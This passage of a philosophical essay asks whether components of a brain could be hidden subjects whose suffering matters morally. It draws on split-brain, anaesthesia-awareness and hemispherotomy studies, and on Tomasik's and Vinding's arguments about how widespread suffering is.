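3. So some brain subsystems are conscious.

The example of the nation with radios supports the second premise, because the citizens would still feel things while running the larger mind. Fischer and colleagues mainly argue against the first premise.

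People sometimes defend the first premise by counting neurons. A fruit fly has about 200,000, and a human brain contains many groups of that size, so if a fly can feel, perhaps each of those groups could too. But size alone doesn't give a group of neurons the relations to stimuli, behaviour and other mental states that functionalism requires. A fly's brain evolved to keep a fly alive, so it connects what the fly senses with what it needs to do. A group of similar size in a human brain evolved to do a small part of what the whole brain does, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if it had the same organisation as a fly's brain. The extra neurons in a large brain may make its vision sharper or its categories finer without creating more copies of whatever produces pain.

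Their point that such theories rest on people's reports also counts against applying them too loosely. Some researchers think consciousness goes with recurrent processing, in which later stages of the brain send signals back to earlier ones. An electron affects other particles, which affect it in return. Someone could call that recurrent processing too, but there are no reports linking that kind of interaction to experience.

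This is a strong objection to finding sufferers by dividing a brain into equal portions. It is a weaker objection to counting a particular circuit as a sufferer because it evaluates damage, learns from it and tries to prevent it. "Behaviour" can also include more than moving a limb. Block pointed out that whoever describes a system decides which signals count as its inputs and outputs, and he was willing to use nerve impulses for both. A functionalist could therefore treat a circuit's signals to its neighbours as its behaviour. The circuit would still need the right internal organisation, and Fischer and colleagues know of no evidence that any circuit has it.

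Their objection does not depend on how much influence a circuit has. A circuit that determines what a man says could easily lack the organisation that pain requires, and it would then have no moral weight of its own.

### Too many subjects

Inner sameness also has an awkward consequence. Your brain minus one neuron is still almost all of your brain, and a copy of it in a tank could presumably be conscious if a computer supplied the missing neuron's signals. If inner duplicates are alike in whether they are conscious, then the slightly smaller brain inside your head is conscious now, and so is every other one you get by leaving out a different neuron.

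Cutter uses this as an argument against physicalism, the view that everything about the mind is ultimately physical. He thinks it is common sense that only one conscious being is sitting in your chair. Physicalism implies that there are a great many, so he concludes that it is false. A dualist, who thinks experience is something more than the physical facts, can hold that there is only one. She might say that all the overlapping parts of a brain affect a single immaterial subject, or that the laws connecting brains with experience apply only to the largest suitable thing.

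He argues that the extra subjects would also distort morality, because larger people would tend to contain far more of them than smaller people. A doctor who could relieve only one of two patients in equal pain ought then to choose the bigger one, which few people would accept.

A physicalist could say that all these subjects share one pain, which should count once. Cutter replies that it is worse for two people to feel a pain than for one to feel it, even if it is literally the same pain. That seems right for two separate people, but much less clear for two things that differ by one neuron. Tomasik faces a similar problem with a system made up of his body and a little of the air in front of his forehead. He thinks we should count such near-duplicates as one, or give them vastly less weight, but he admits he has no satisfactory rule for doing this.

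Even if someone found such a rule, it would not exclude the miserable pilot in your knee, because she is not a near-duplicate of you and your pain doesn't include hers. Output-dependence would give the pilot no weight if she had no effect on what you did, but it can't exclude your brain minus one neuron, which has nearly as much control over your speech as the whole brain does.

### Influence and nesting

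An anti-nesting principle can therefore exclude components that output-dependence would count, and vice versa. Suppose two circuits in a man's brain would each be conscious in isolation. One belongs to the large network with the highest φ and controls what he says. The other is cut off from that network and affects nothing he says, does or remembers.

| View | The controlling circuit | The cut-off circuit |
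|---|---|---|
| Output-dependence | Counts | Doesn't count |
| The exclusion rule | Doesn't count | Can count |
| Putnam's and Kammerer's rules | Can count | Can count |
| Inner sameness | Counts | Counts |

Under the exclusion rule, the controlling circuit has no moral weight of its own because it is part of a larger subject. Its influence doesn't change this, and if that influence comes from close connections to the rest of the network, those connections may be why the circuit isn't a separate subject. Tononi and Koch also think that nerve cells in the eye and spinal cord lie outside the main complex, although these cells greatly affect what a person sees and does.

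If the cut-off circuit has a φ above zero and doesn't overlap with anything more integrated, it is a subject according to the theory, though perhaps a very faint one. So someone who wants to dismiss it can't use the exclusion rule, because being cut off is what would allow it to be conscious.

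## What do cases of experience without report show?

The cut-off circuit has partial counterparts in real patients. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting connections between large parts of the brain, and researchers have tested such patients for more than sixty years to find out whether a disconnected part has experiences that the patient can't describe.

Other patients also have experiences they can't report, because they forget the pain they felt or lie awake unable to move. If a man feels his operation and later forgets it, a whole person had the experience, and he lacks only one of the usual ways of showing it. We can learn from his case which outputs people need in order to be in pain, but not whether a part of his brain ever feels something that he doesn't. For that we need evidence from split-brain patients.

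### Patients who moan and forget

A patient on midazolam can moan through an endoscopy, forget it and go home believing it was painless. Doctors often judge a sedative by asking patients afterwards how satisfied they were. Von Delius, Hollweck and colleagues (2007) point out in *Midazolam-pain, but one cannot remember it* that this method is misleading, because the amnesia conceals pain that the patients suffered.

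Tomasik cites their survey of German doctors. They gave 12 questions to 115 endoscopists and assistants at sedation courses in three southern German cities. The participants had a median of 18 years' experience. 98% of the doctors thought that patients feel pain under midazolam but don't remember it, and 92% said that patients sometimes moan aloud.

These figures describe what doctors believe, since nobody examined patients for the survey. People who sign up for a course on sedation may also be unhappier than most with the drugs they use. But people on midazolam still learn from reward and punishment, so a patient who moans, fights the doctor and learns from the experience is doing most of what people in pain do, and mainly lacks the explicit memory. This weakens the objection that moaning and pulling away are reflexes that might continue in a patient who feels nothing, which would be stronger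 if the patients only flinched.

### A hand that the drug doesn't reach

During many operations, anaesthetists give a drug that paralyses the muscles. If the anaesthetic is too weak, the patient may wake up and be unable to show it. *General Anesthesia* describes the isolated-forearm technique, which lets such a patient respond. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm before injecting the paralysing drug, so the drug never reaches the forearm. Someone then asks the patient to squeeze their hand.

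Robert Sanders's team in 2017 and Richard Lennertz's in 2023 used this technique just after the anaesthetist had put a breathing tube into the patient's windpipe. About 5% of patients respond at that moment, according to *General Anesthesia*, and younger people respond more often. The researchers who published the 5% figure consider it conservative. Patients rarely remember these episodes, so an anaesthetist who only asked the next morning would miss nearly all of them.

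A single squeeze could be a twitch, or an automatic response to a familiar instruction, as when a sleeping man mumbles "yes" to his wife. The anaesthetist can make both explanations less likely by asking for something more specific, such as two squeezes. Even a patient who understands every word may not be in pain, because some anaesthetics and painkillers relieve distress without removing awareness. So 5% is an estimate of how many patients are aware of their surroundings just after the tube goes in, and the proportion who suffer could be much lower.

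People who respond to nothing may still be having experiences. For *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, researchers gave 39 healthy men one of two anaesthetics until they stopped responding, then woke them and interviewed them immediately. They also woke and interviewed men who had fallen asleep. Most of the men described experiences from when they were unresponsive. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* reports dreams or similar experiences in 15 of 18 people who had taken dexmedetomidine, 5 of 11 who had taken sevoflurane and 4 of 11 who had taken propofol. None of them had noticed what was going on in the room.

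Some of these dreams may have happened while the volunteers were waking up. But the results make it risky to assume that someone who isn't moving is unconscious. A patient who slept another hour would probably have forgotten the dream.

### Answering without moving

Some people with severe brain injuries can follow instructions in their heads even though they can't squeeze a hand. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes the best-known case, from 2006. A 23-year-old woman had been in a vegetative state for five months, meaning she was awake at times but showed no sign of awareness. Adrian Owen and his colleagues put her in a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each task activated the same brain regions as it did in healthy volunteers.

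*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of such patients. It covered 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres. Examiners first gave each patient a standard bedside test, and 241 showed no response to commands. The researchers then asked patients to perform a task, such as imagining opening and closing a hand, while recording their brain activity with functional MRI, electrodes on the scalp (EEG) or both. Of the 241, 60 (25%) followed the instruction. The bedside test had classed 28 of those 60 as comatose or vegetative.

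Of the 79 patients who had both kinds of recording, 36 responded on at least one, a higher proportion than among the other patients. The true proportion is uncertain, because the centres didn't choose patients at random and the response rate ranged from 2% to 45% between centres.

The word "tennis" might activate the brain's movement areas by itself, without the patient understanding it. Some patients process language while showing no evidence of conscious processing, and *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* puts them in a separate category. Bodien and colleagues reply that their tasks require patients to keep up the effort for minutes, which takes attention and short-term memory as well as language. That answer is convincing for a patient who starts and stops on request. A remaining concern is that the two kinds of recording agreed about the same patient hardly more often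 than expected by chance, scoring between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suggest that patients' awareness may fluctuate, or that the methods measure different things.

The tests also miss many people. Another 112 patients in the study visibly followed commands at the bedside, but the recordings picked up a response in only 43 of them, or 38%. A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that a patient can't follow commands. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 25% chance that a patient can, and the test detects 38% of those who can and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the doctor should lower the estimate only to about 17%.

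### Which views do these patients refute?

These cases refute any view on which a pain matters only if the person speaks of it or remembers it. But on the most careful version of output-dependence, a cry or a deliberate act within a day is enough. Patients on midazolam cry out, and patients with a free forearm squeeze a hand, so their pain matters on this view.

The view has more trouble with the patients in Bodien's study. Suppose one of them also can't form lasting memories, and a nurse turns her over and hurts her broken hip. She doesn't cry out or move, and tomorrow she will have forgotten it. If she is in pain, nothing in her brain that contributes to the pain has affected any output on the list. A defender could add private mental acts to the list, such as wishing that the nurse would stop. But a bystander can't observe a wish, and if private mental acts count as outputs, it is unclear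 why a circuit's private reactions shouldn't count too.

These cases don't count against the broadcast condition, under which a signal matters only if its content spreads through the brain, because none of the people in them is known to have felt something that only one part of their brain had registered. To imagine playing tennis for minutes, a patient has to understand a sentence, keep it in mind and direct her attention, and global workspace theory explains these abilities by broadcast. A patient on midazolam probably broadcasts the pain and then fails to store it. Dreams are compatible with the condition too, because a dreaming brain may have its own broadcasts even while it doesn't respond to its surroundings.

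### One brain and two hands

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of nerve fibres between the left and right halves of the brain. In a callosotomy, surgeons cut it to stop seizures from spreading. Each half mainly receives signals from the opposite side of the visual field and the opposite hand, and controls that hand. Speech usually depends on the left half. So if a researcher briefly shows a picture on the far left, the information goes to the right half, and after the operation it may have no good route to speech.

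Roger Sperry won a Nobel Prize for his experiments on split-brain patients, which he described in his lecture, *Some effects of disconnecting the cerebral hemispheres* (Sperry, 1981). A patient who sees a word flashed on the left says that she knows nothing about it, but picks out the matching object with her left hand. Patients could also find an object from a spoken description such as "a measuring instrument". Michael Miller, a neuroscientist at UC Santa Barbara, says that if a researcher puts a comb in a patient's left hand and tells him to use it, the patient runs it through his hair.

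Sperry's group also looked for signs of a self in the right half of the brain. They showed patients pictures through a contact lens that blocked part of their view, so that only the right half received the images. Patients recognised themselves, their families and their pets, and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to people they liked or disliked. They also seemed to grasp why people need fire insurance. Sperry concluded that each half had its own perceptions and its own chain of memories, which the other half couldn't access.

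If he was right, each of these patients contains another subject whom the speaking subject can't notice. That would be the clearest known example of hidden experience, in a human brain that is ordinary except for one missing bundle of fibres.

A patient known as P.S. seemed to strengthen the case. He could use language with both halves of his brain, and *A divided mind* (1977) presents him as the first split-brain patient who clearly had two conscious processes. But having language in both halves also made him unusual, and his right half might have been able to do things that most people's can't.

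### One subject or two?

Some experiments can be interpreted either way. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes one in which researchers flashed a digit on a patient's left. He guessed aloud what it was, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether he should guess higher or lower, until he reached the right answer. This looks like a conversation between two people, but it could also be one person who knows the digit, can't find the word for it and uses his hand to help.

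The patients' everyday lives suggest that each is one person. They behave normally and say they feel the same as before the operation. However, the left half of the brain produces these statements, and a subject in the right half might have no way to contradict them. Still, the right half partly controls a hand, and one might expect a frustrated second subject to have used it to make itself known during decades of ordinary life.

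Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, challenged the experiments themselves. They tested two patients whose brain scans confirmed that surgery had completely cut the corpus callosum. As is standard, the patients couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they could report when something appeared anywhere in their field of view and identify it far better than chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words. This was also true on the trials where they felt confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception without creating a second perceiver.

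On this interpretation, one subject has two streams of experience that don't fit together. De Haan and colleagues compare it to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync. *Visual integration across fixation* offers some support from two later experiments. In these, a patient could combine information from the two sides deliberately but not automatically, and was unaware that the automatic process had failed.

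There are other ways to explain how a patient could name something on the left. Fibres deeper in the brain still connect the two halves, and each half has some control over the arm on its own side. The halves may also cue each other. If a picture on the left makes the patient's eyes or face move slightly, the movement can serve as a hint to the other half, which works well when there are only a few possible answers. De Haan and his co-authors, who included people from both sides of the dispute, agreed that the evidence couldn't yet settle whether these patients have one consciousness or two.

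Newer results favour a deeper division. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. One of them, TJ, insisted that she felt nothing when the researchers put an object in her left hand, so they stopped that test after one attempt. But when they touched one of her fingers, she pointed to the spot with the thumb of the same hand correctly in all 26 trials across both hands. When she had to indicate the matching spot on her other hand, she was right in only 4 of 30 trials, which is no better than guessing.

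TJ also tried to copy patterns with coloured blocks. With her right hand, she couldn't even arrange four blocks in a square, and she said that something was wrong with her eyesight. With her left hand, she quickly completed five of six patterns. Her explanation must have been wrong, since her eyesight was the same throughout.

The other patients' results were less clear. NR named five of five objects in his right hand and three of five in his left. Bekir and colleagues count the left-hand result as a failure because three correct answers could be luck, but with so few trials it could equally be a partial success. He also completed every block pattern with both hands.

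Miller has since repeated Pinto's task with some of these German patients, using a camera to track their eyes because a patient who glances sideways can show the same picture to both halves of the brain. He found no sign of a single system in control, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), the programme of a symposium at which Edward de Haan again defended the opposite view. The time since surgery may explain part of the disagreement. Earlier patients had often lived with a divided brain for many years before researchers tested them, and could have learned to pass cues between the halves, whereas the three in Bekir's study had their operations less than three years before testing.

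De Haan and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't rely on hands or speech. Researchers would ask a patient to choose freely among four options and to signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, as Owen's patient did with tennis. They would decode the choice from each half of the brain separately. Two people who chose independently would agree only about a quarter of the time. If the halves agreed no more often than that, it would be hard to argue that one person was choosing.

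### What a second subject would mean

If the right half of TJ's brain is a subject of its own, that is consistent with output-dependence, because the right half controls her left hand and so affects what she deliberately does. Every experiment of this kind relies on such an effect, so divided brains refute only the idea that a component has to affect speech to matter morally.

They are a bigger problem for the view that a broadcast must reach the whole brain. A signal in TJ's right half can't spread freely to her left, so if she has two subjects, a broadcast through half a brain is enough for experience. Workspace theory can allow for this. De Haan and colleagues note that it seems to predict two consciousnesses after the operation, because each half has its own prefrontal cortex to broadcast from. But "global" then has to mean something like "throughout whatever is still connected", which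 raises the question of how small a connected system can be.

Most of these experiments concern words, shapes and touches, and pain may behave differently. Sperry found that emotions were hard to confine to one half of the brain. If a picture shown to one half upset a patient, the feeling spread quickly to the other, probably through the brainstem, which callosotomy leaves intact. The patient could use the feeling as a clue to a picture she couldn't name. De Haan and colleagues cite a scanning study in which painful stimulation of one hand activated a touch area on both sides of patients' brains.

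So awareness of a picture might stay in the right half, but probably not much of the distress that the picture caused. If only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter morally, then the experiences that matter are also the least likely to stay hidden. Some of the distress could still fail to reach the left half, and no one has measured how much.

### Before the cut

None of this concerns an intact brain. Fischer and colleagues doubt that small groups of neurons would be conscious if they operated alone, but their doubt doesn't apply to half a brain. Surgeons have removed or disconnected half the brain in some patients with epilepsy, and those patients stay conscious with the other half.

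It is harder to say whether the half was already a subject when it was part of a whole brain. Researchers who accept that there are two minds after callosotomy disagree about this. De Haan and colleagues report the view that if there are two consciousnesses after the operation, there were two all along, which some people take as a reason to doubt that there are two at all. Christof Koch told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium that the German results support integrated information theory's prediction that the second mind appears suddenly during the operation.

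One of Bekir's patients, BT, shows that a brain can keep working as one with only about a centimetre of the corpus callosum, at the back. It remained because the surgeons had to stop early. Bekir and colleagues expected him to combine sights from the two sides but not touches, but he did everything normally. He matched touches between his hands in ten trials out of ten and correctly compared numbers of fingers on his left and right in nine out of ten. They tested him about six years after his operation, so his brain may have reorganised itself around the remaining fibres.

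Circuits in a healthy brain usually have many connections to their neighbours. If a centimetre of fibres is enough to remove every sign of a second subject, we should expect few hidden subjects on the scale of a hemisphere in people who haven't had surgery. This evidence only concerns what information the two halves share, though. BT's remaining fibres let him report what either half registers, and we would see this whether his brain contained one subject or two that shared nearly everything. If there were two, any misery in his right half wouldn't be secret, because he could tell us about it.

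### Cortex with no way out

Hemispherotomy goes much further than callosotomy. Surgeons disconnect a diseased half of the cortex, or a large part of it, from the other half, the brainstem and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. They leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. It receives no signals from the eyes, ears or skin, though in some patients it still receives signals about smells, and it can't control any muscles. A child who has had this operation can go to school and talk to her friends.

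If this tissue has experiences, they are completely hidden. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) used functional MRI to look for signs of them in two children. The isolated half still had organised networks, and a computer classified its activity as similar to that of minimally conscious patients. A later study of more patients found that one of the surviving networks was the one active when people daydream. The researchers raised the possibility that the isolated cortex is an "island of awareness" with dreams of its own.

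Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, point out that such networks also persist in coma, deep sleep and general anaesthesia. They used EEG instead, which doctors already use to judge how deeply unconscious a patient is. They studied ten children. Surgeons isolated an entire half of the cortex in seven of them and a large region at the back of one half in the other three. The researchers compared recordings made while the children were awake, before the operation and at least six months after it.

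The main measure was how the strength of the brain's electrical activity falls as its frequency rises. Roughly,

*P*(*f*) = *c* × *f*ˣ

where *P* is the power at frequency *f*, *c* is a constant and *x* is a negative number, the spectral exponent. If *x* is −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter. If *x* is −3, it cuts the power to an eighth, so slow waves dominate more. (These values are only examples.) In earlier research, the exponent became more negative as people lost consciousness, and it stayed closer to its waking value in people who dreamed under the drug ketamine.

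In all ten children, the exponent of the isolated cortex became more negative after surgery. Colombo and colleagues compared the results with recordings from 44 healthy children, awake and asleep. The isolated cortex had an exponent between those of the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep, when vivid dreams are less common, while the connected half looked awake. Some children had lived for nearly three years with half of their cortex apparently in deep sleep even when they were awake.

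The researchers provisionally infer that the isolated cortex has reduced awareness or none. Deep sleep is a good but imperfect guide to this. In a large survey, people reported no experience in about 70% of cases from the deepest stage. But in other experiments that woke people from non-REM sleep, they reported a dream with some content after between 12% and 45% of awakenings. People with a genetic condition called Angelman syndrome have strong slow waves while fully conscious. The waves in the isolated cortex were also weaker and longer than those of real sleep, so the comparison isn't exact.

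Hidden experience therefore looks unlikely, though possible, in these children's isolated cortex. This conclusion doesn't automatically extend to circuits in an intact brain. The healthy half also lost all its connections to the other half, yet it stayed awake. Colombo and colleagues conclude that the isolated cortex fell into slow waves mainly because it had lost input from deeper structures, such as the thalamus, that help keep the cortex awake. A circuit in a healthy brain still gets that input, even if it doesn't influence speech. So the slow waves don't show that cortex goes to sleep whenever it stops affecting what a person does.

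Output-dependence implies that the isolated cortex has no moral weight, whatever the recordings look like. But if they had looked like those of a terrified, wide-awake child, few parents would have been comforted to hear that the terror could never affect anything their daughter said.

### Asking for a hidden part

Finding hidden experience in an intact brain would be more useful. The psychologist Ernest Hilgard thought he had done so in the 1970s. He hypnotised volunteers, suggested that they would feel no pain and had them put a hand in ice water. They reported little or no pain. Hilgard then told them that a hidden part of them might know more about what was happening, and asked that part to answer. Some volunteers now reported much more pain, and Hilgard called the source of these answers the "hidden observer".

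If Hilgard was right, hypnosis had split off a pain from the person who usually speaks, and the hidden part went on feeling it. But the volunteers knew from his instructions what kind of answer he expected. When Nicholas Spanos and his colleagues changed the instructions to imply that the hidden part would feel less pain than the hypnotised person, volunteers reported that it did.

Some of Hilgard's volunteers might still have had a hidden pain, but Spanos's results remove most of the reason to believe it, because the same procedure can produce a hidden observer who feels more pain or one who feels less. It seems more likely that the volunteers were acting out, probably in good faith, what they thought hypnosis was supposed to do.

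Blindsight is a better-established effect. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their field of view, but they guess what is there far better than chance. Researchers still dispute whether any part of such a brain has any visual experience of what is there.

### Nothing to squeeze with

All the successful tests gave somebody or something a way to respond. The anaesthetist's cuff left the patient able to move one hand, Owen used a brain scanner to detect answers given by imagining a game of tennis, and Sperry showed a picture on the side where the patient could reply with her left hand. If researchers can find hidden experience only by providing a way to respond, they can't find it in a component that has no way to respond. We can't conclude that such components feel nothing, because these tests would miss any experience they had.

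EEG can record from tissue that can't respond, but Colombo's team could interpret the slow waves only because other people had slept, woken up and said whether they had been dreaming. Those reports came from people with a whole cortex. They may be a fair guide to half a cortex, which is built in much the same way, but are a much poorer guide to a circuit a thousandth of that size, which might never produce the pattern of a waking brain even if it could feel. Colombo and colleagues urge caution about judging consciousness from physical signs alone in tissue that can't respond.

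Better tests are possible for some cases. Colombo and colleagues suggest sending a magnetic pulse into the isolated cortex and measuring how complex the response is. This method has detected consciousness in people with strong slow waves. If the tissue still receives smells, researchers could also check whether it responds differently to familiar ones. They would learn more from both tests about large pieces of cortex than about small circuits, because they would again have to rely on what they know from people who can report.

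Engineers might one day connect a silent circuit in a healthy brain to a loudspeaker. They would have to choose which patterns of activity produce which words, so hearing "ouch" would tell us about their choice, not about the circuit. A circuit that could learn to use the loudspeaker for its own ends, as a patient learns to use a free hand, would be far more convincing evidence of experience, but it would no longer be silent.

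## Could a part be badly off while the whole is well?

A brain circuit that cannot report its feelings may not feel what its owner feels. If it always did, people could ignore such circuits and still choose well nearly all the time. For example, a painkiller might spare a woman 10 units of pain and spare hidden sufferers in her brain another 5 (all numbers here are invented). A doctor who had never thought about hidden sufferers would underestimate the benefit by a third, which could matter if she had one dose and two patients, but she would be right that the drug helps. If the drug instead made the hidden sufferers worse off by 15 units, it would do more harm than good without the doctor or the patient ever finding out.

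The patient's welfare and that of the hidden subjects might also be unrelated. Fischer and colleagues point out that if we can't tell whether an act helps or harms hidden subjects, their welfare "cancels out" for anyone who simply maximises expected welfare. If the drug is as likely to raise their welfare by 15 units as to lower it by 15, the expected effect on them is zero, and the doctor need only consider her patient. Even if the odds were uneven, she would have to be more than five-sixths sure that the drug harms them before the expected harm exceeded her patient's gain of 10 units. If far more were at stake for the hidden subjects, though, a slightly higher chance of harm than of benefit would be enough to outweigh that gain.

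Evolution gives some reason to expect a part's welfare to differ from the whole's. A man's pain makes him pull his hand out of a fire, so natural selection could favour brains in which pain goes with injury. Fischer and colleagues observe that if a hidden subject's feelings never change what the animal does, selection does not keep them matched to the feelings the animal shows. So the components that output-dependence dismisses are the ones whose welfare we have least reason to expect to match the whole animal's. But Fischer and colleagues also mention, as a consideration on the other side, that some neurons may help to produce the pain people report and play no part in their pleasure. A component that contained such neurons would be likelier to feel bad than good, perhaps at the same moments as the person.

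### Miserable citizens and a contented mind

On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik returns to the nation whose citizens run a single mind by radio. The citizens could all be tired and miserable while the mind is happy and relaxed, because its mood depends on which signals they send, not on how they feel. This is his most convincing example, since we already know that citizens can be miserable. It shows that a whole and its parts can fare differently if both are subjects, but not whether any parts of a brain are subjects.

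Tomasik's next example is the enteric nervous system, a network of neurons in the gut that works largely on its own and exchanges signals with the brain. He thinks it may have some degree of consciousness. He asks readers to imagine that alcohol makes it suffer while the man drinking enjoys his evening. He says he invented this effect of alcohol, because he has no idea what would be good or bad for a gut. Serious trouble in the gut usually makes the person feel sick too, so if one ever does badly while the other does well, it is probably over something minor.

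Tomasik also quotes a woman who writes under the name Swimmer963 about having a Pap smear, a test for cervical cancer. She had decided that five minutes of pain every few years was worth it, but some part of her never accepted the reasoning, and she screamed during the test. Tomasik argues that a person's weaker impulses may not consent even when the strongest one does. Most people would say instead that one woman had mixed feelings. She also protested aloud, so her case tells us little about circuits that never affect speech.

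If a separate subject did lie behind such a protest, a woman who agreed to a painful test would be agreeing partly on someone else's behalf, like a parent who takes a toddler to be vaccinated. Parents are allowed to do this, but they have to take the toddler's pain into account. *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?* (2022) argues that ordinary adults may well contain "non-agential subjects", its term for subjects inside an organism who have morally significant experiences but aren't responsible for some or all of what the organism voluntarily does.

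The most extreme case on Reducing Suffering is a paradise in which advanced computers simulate human-like people who live in bliss and never suffer in any way they could notice. Their minds still contain signals that fail to gain control of action and processes that can't report anything, and the computers' operating systems run processes of their own. If any of these can suffer, the paradise contains suffering that its inhabitants could discover only through philosophy. Tomasik suggests that such a utopia might contain more suffering than galaxies full of paperclip factories, because human-like minds have cleverer parts than factory robots do. He doesn't expect a utopia, and he adds that whoever ran the factories might cause a great deal of suffering in other ways.

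The inhabitants' happiness is not evidence against this, but the argument assumes that losing a contest inside a mind makes a signal worse off.

### Did the circuit want to win?

A woman in a garden sees a coiled hose that looks a little like a snake. One coalition of neurons would make her afraid and have her flee, while a competing coalition would have her treat the object as a hose. The hose coalition wins, and she steps over the hose and thinks no more about it. Did anything go badly for the fear coalition?

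Tomasik, who made up the case, isn't sure that brains work this way. It may be like the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see in either of two ways but only one at a time. Or a fast route to the amygdala, a region involved in fear, may act first, and the slower cortex may correct it a moment later. In that case the fear would have occurred and then ended, rather than losing a contest.

If there was a contest, the fear coalition may have been trying to make her run, in which case it failed. Or it may only have been signalling how much the hose looked like a snake, with no stake in whether she ran. Reducing Suffering compares this to a job application. The form alone doesn't show whether the applicant wants the job or only wants the firm to have full information. We would need to know more about the applicant, such as whether the thought of being hired pleases her, whether she plans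 how to improve her chances, and whether she has sent the selection committee cookies.

Tomasik looks for similar context in the brain, starting with local effects. If the fear coalition only contributed an interpretation, it was probably just reporting. If it had already begun to raise her heart rate and teach her to avoid such places, it seems to have been trying to escape. Yet someone could answer that it wanted only as much influence as it got and was content for another coalition to stop it there. Tomasik finds this answer hard to refute but thinks it would excuse too much. A hunter who kills a rabbit instantly could say that the rabbit only wanted to do what it had already done. We might reply that the rabbit had prepared to stay alive, but raising the heart rate is a small preparation too.

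Another sign would be a renewed attempt. Some of the arousal might linger, so that a rustle in the leaves a few moments later startles her more than it otherwise would. This looks like a coalition that hasn't given up. But a footballer can lose on Saturday, accept the result and still play the next match, so trying again needn't mean that the coalition minds having lost.

Tomasik thinks a losing coalition is most clearly frustrated when it survives and its own signals register the defeat as bad, but he doubts that losing coalitions send themselves such signals. He finds learning more persuasive. If a coalition changed its approach after losing in order to lose less often, it would seem to have a fairly clear preference for winning. A stubborn critic could still say that it adjusted without minding the loss.

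A man who gets an electric shock recoils, shouts and stays away from the socket from then on. The critic could say here too that he just wanted to do these things. Nobody believes this, because suffering fits everything else he does so much better. An alternative reading is always available, so its strength depends on how much behaviour it has to explain away. In the garden that is very little, because the coalition did nothing but lose, and this gives us almost no reason to feel sorry for it.

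These tests also bear on output-dependence, because they mostly check for influence. If the fear coalition taught the woman to avoid that part of the garden, it affected what she deliberately does, so a believer in output-dependence would already count it. The awkward case for the view is a coalition that keeps changing its tactics and still loses every time. Its changes of tactics would be good evidence that it wants something, but it would have no effect on anything she says, does or remembers. Tomasik describes a coalition that learns from defeat, but only as a possibility.

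Whether a preference exists can also depend on where we draw the boundary of an agent. Tomasik credits Caspar Oesterheld with this point and imagines an artificial neuron that votes for one action and has a mechanism for sabotaging its rivals. If we treat that neuron as an agent, its rivals are victims, but if we treat the whole network as one agent, it "prefers" the sabotage and there are no victims. This is acceptable for preferences that an observer attributes to a system, but a felt pain would hurt wherever we drew the boundary. So even good evidence that a coalition's preferences were frustrated would not be evidence that it suffered.

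### Putting numbers on interpretations

Tomasik's answer to all these competing readings is to use every one of them, weighted by how well it fits. In the notation of Reducing Suffering, where *P* is a physical process and *C* is a concept that might describe it,

value(*P*) = the sum, over all concepts *C*, of [value(*C*) × plausibility(*P*, *C*)]

The plausibilities add up to 1. Tomasik's example is a video game enemy that attacks the player and defends itself until the player kills it. Seriously frustrating someone's goals is normally very bad, so he suggests a value of −100 for that concept. But the enemy is so simple that it barely has goals, so the concept's plausibility is very low here. If we set it at 0.0001, killing the enemy has a value of −0.01, a hundredth as bad as stubbing a toe, which he puts at −1. With a plausibility of 0.01, the two would be equally bad.

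The result therefore depends almost entirely on a number that nobody knows how to measure. Tomasik admits this, and says that choosing it takes a long and subjective process of deciding how far we want to apply a concept. For him the number isn't a probability, because there is no hidden fact to be uncertain about. He compares the question to asking whether a waist-high boulder on a beach is a table or a chair. It is slightly like both, and adding a tablecloth would make it more like a table, while adding a backrest would make it more like a chair. Anyone who thinks there is a fact about whether the fear coalition feels anything should use the probability that it does. The arithmetic stays the same, but evidence could then show that the number was wrong.

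Requiring the weights to add up to 1 also creates a technical problem. The requirement makes sense for rival explanations, of which only one can be true, but Tomasik's concepts can all apply at once. A man who stubs his toe is in pain, and he is also made of carbon. If both descriptions fit him perfectly and share the weight equally, his pain counts for half as much, for a reason that has nothing to do with pain. Dropping the requirement would solve this, but then we might count the same harm twice, once as "in pain" and once as "not getting what he wants".

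### How specific is suffering?

On Tomasik's formula, almost any process counts a little, because almost anything slightly resembles a frustrated goal. Magnus Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, argues that people who are this open-minded about very simple systems overlook good evidence. Some people have genetic conditions that seem to leave them unable to feel pain, or to suffer at all. Their brains still contain subatomic particles, living cells, electrical signals and information processing, as do the brains of people who feel fine at the moment, so none of these can be enough to produce suffering.

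Perhaps those brains contain suffering that their owners can't detect. Vinding replies that this wouldn't rescue the idea that suffering is everywhere, because the experiences these people do have also depend on particles, cells and signals, yet contain no suffering. But this reply assumes that if the parts of a process suffered, the experience it produces would be unpleasant. The nation with radios is a counterexample, because its miserable citizens perform all the functions of a contented mind. Vinding's argument shows that ordinary cell activity isn't enough to make a *person* suffer, but not that the activity contains no suffering of its own.

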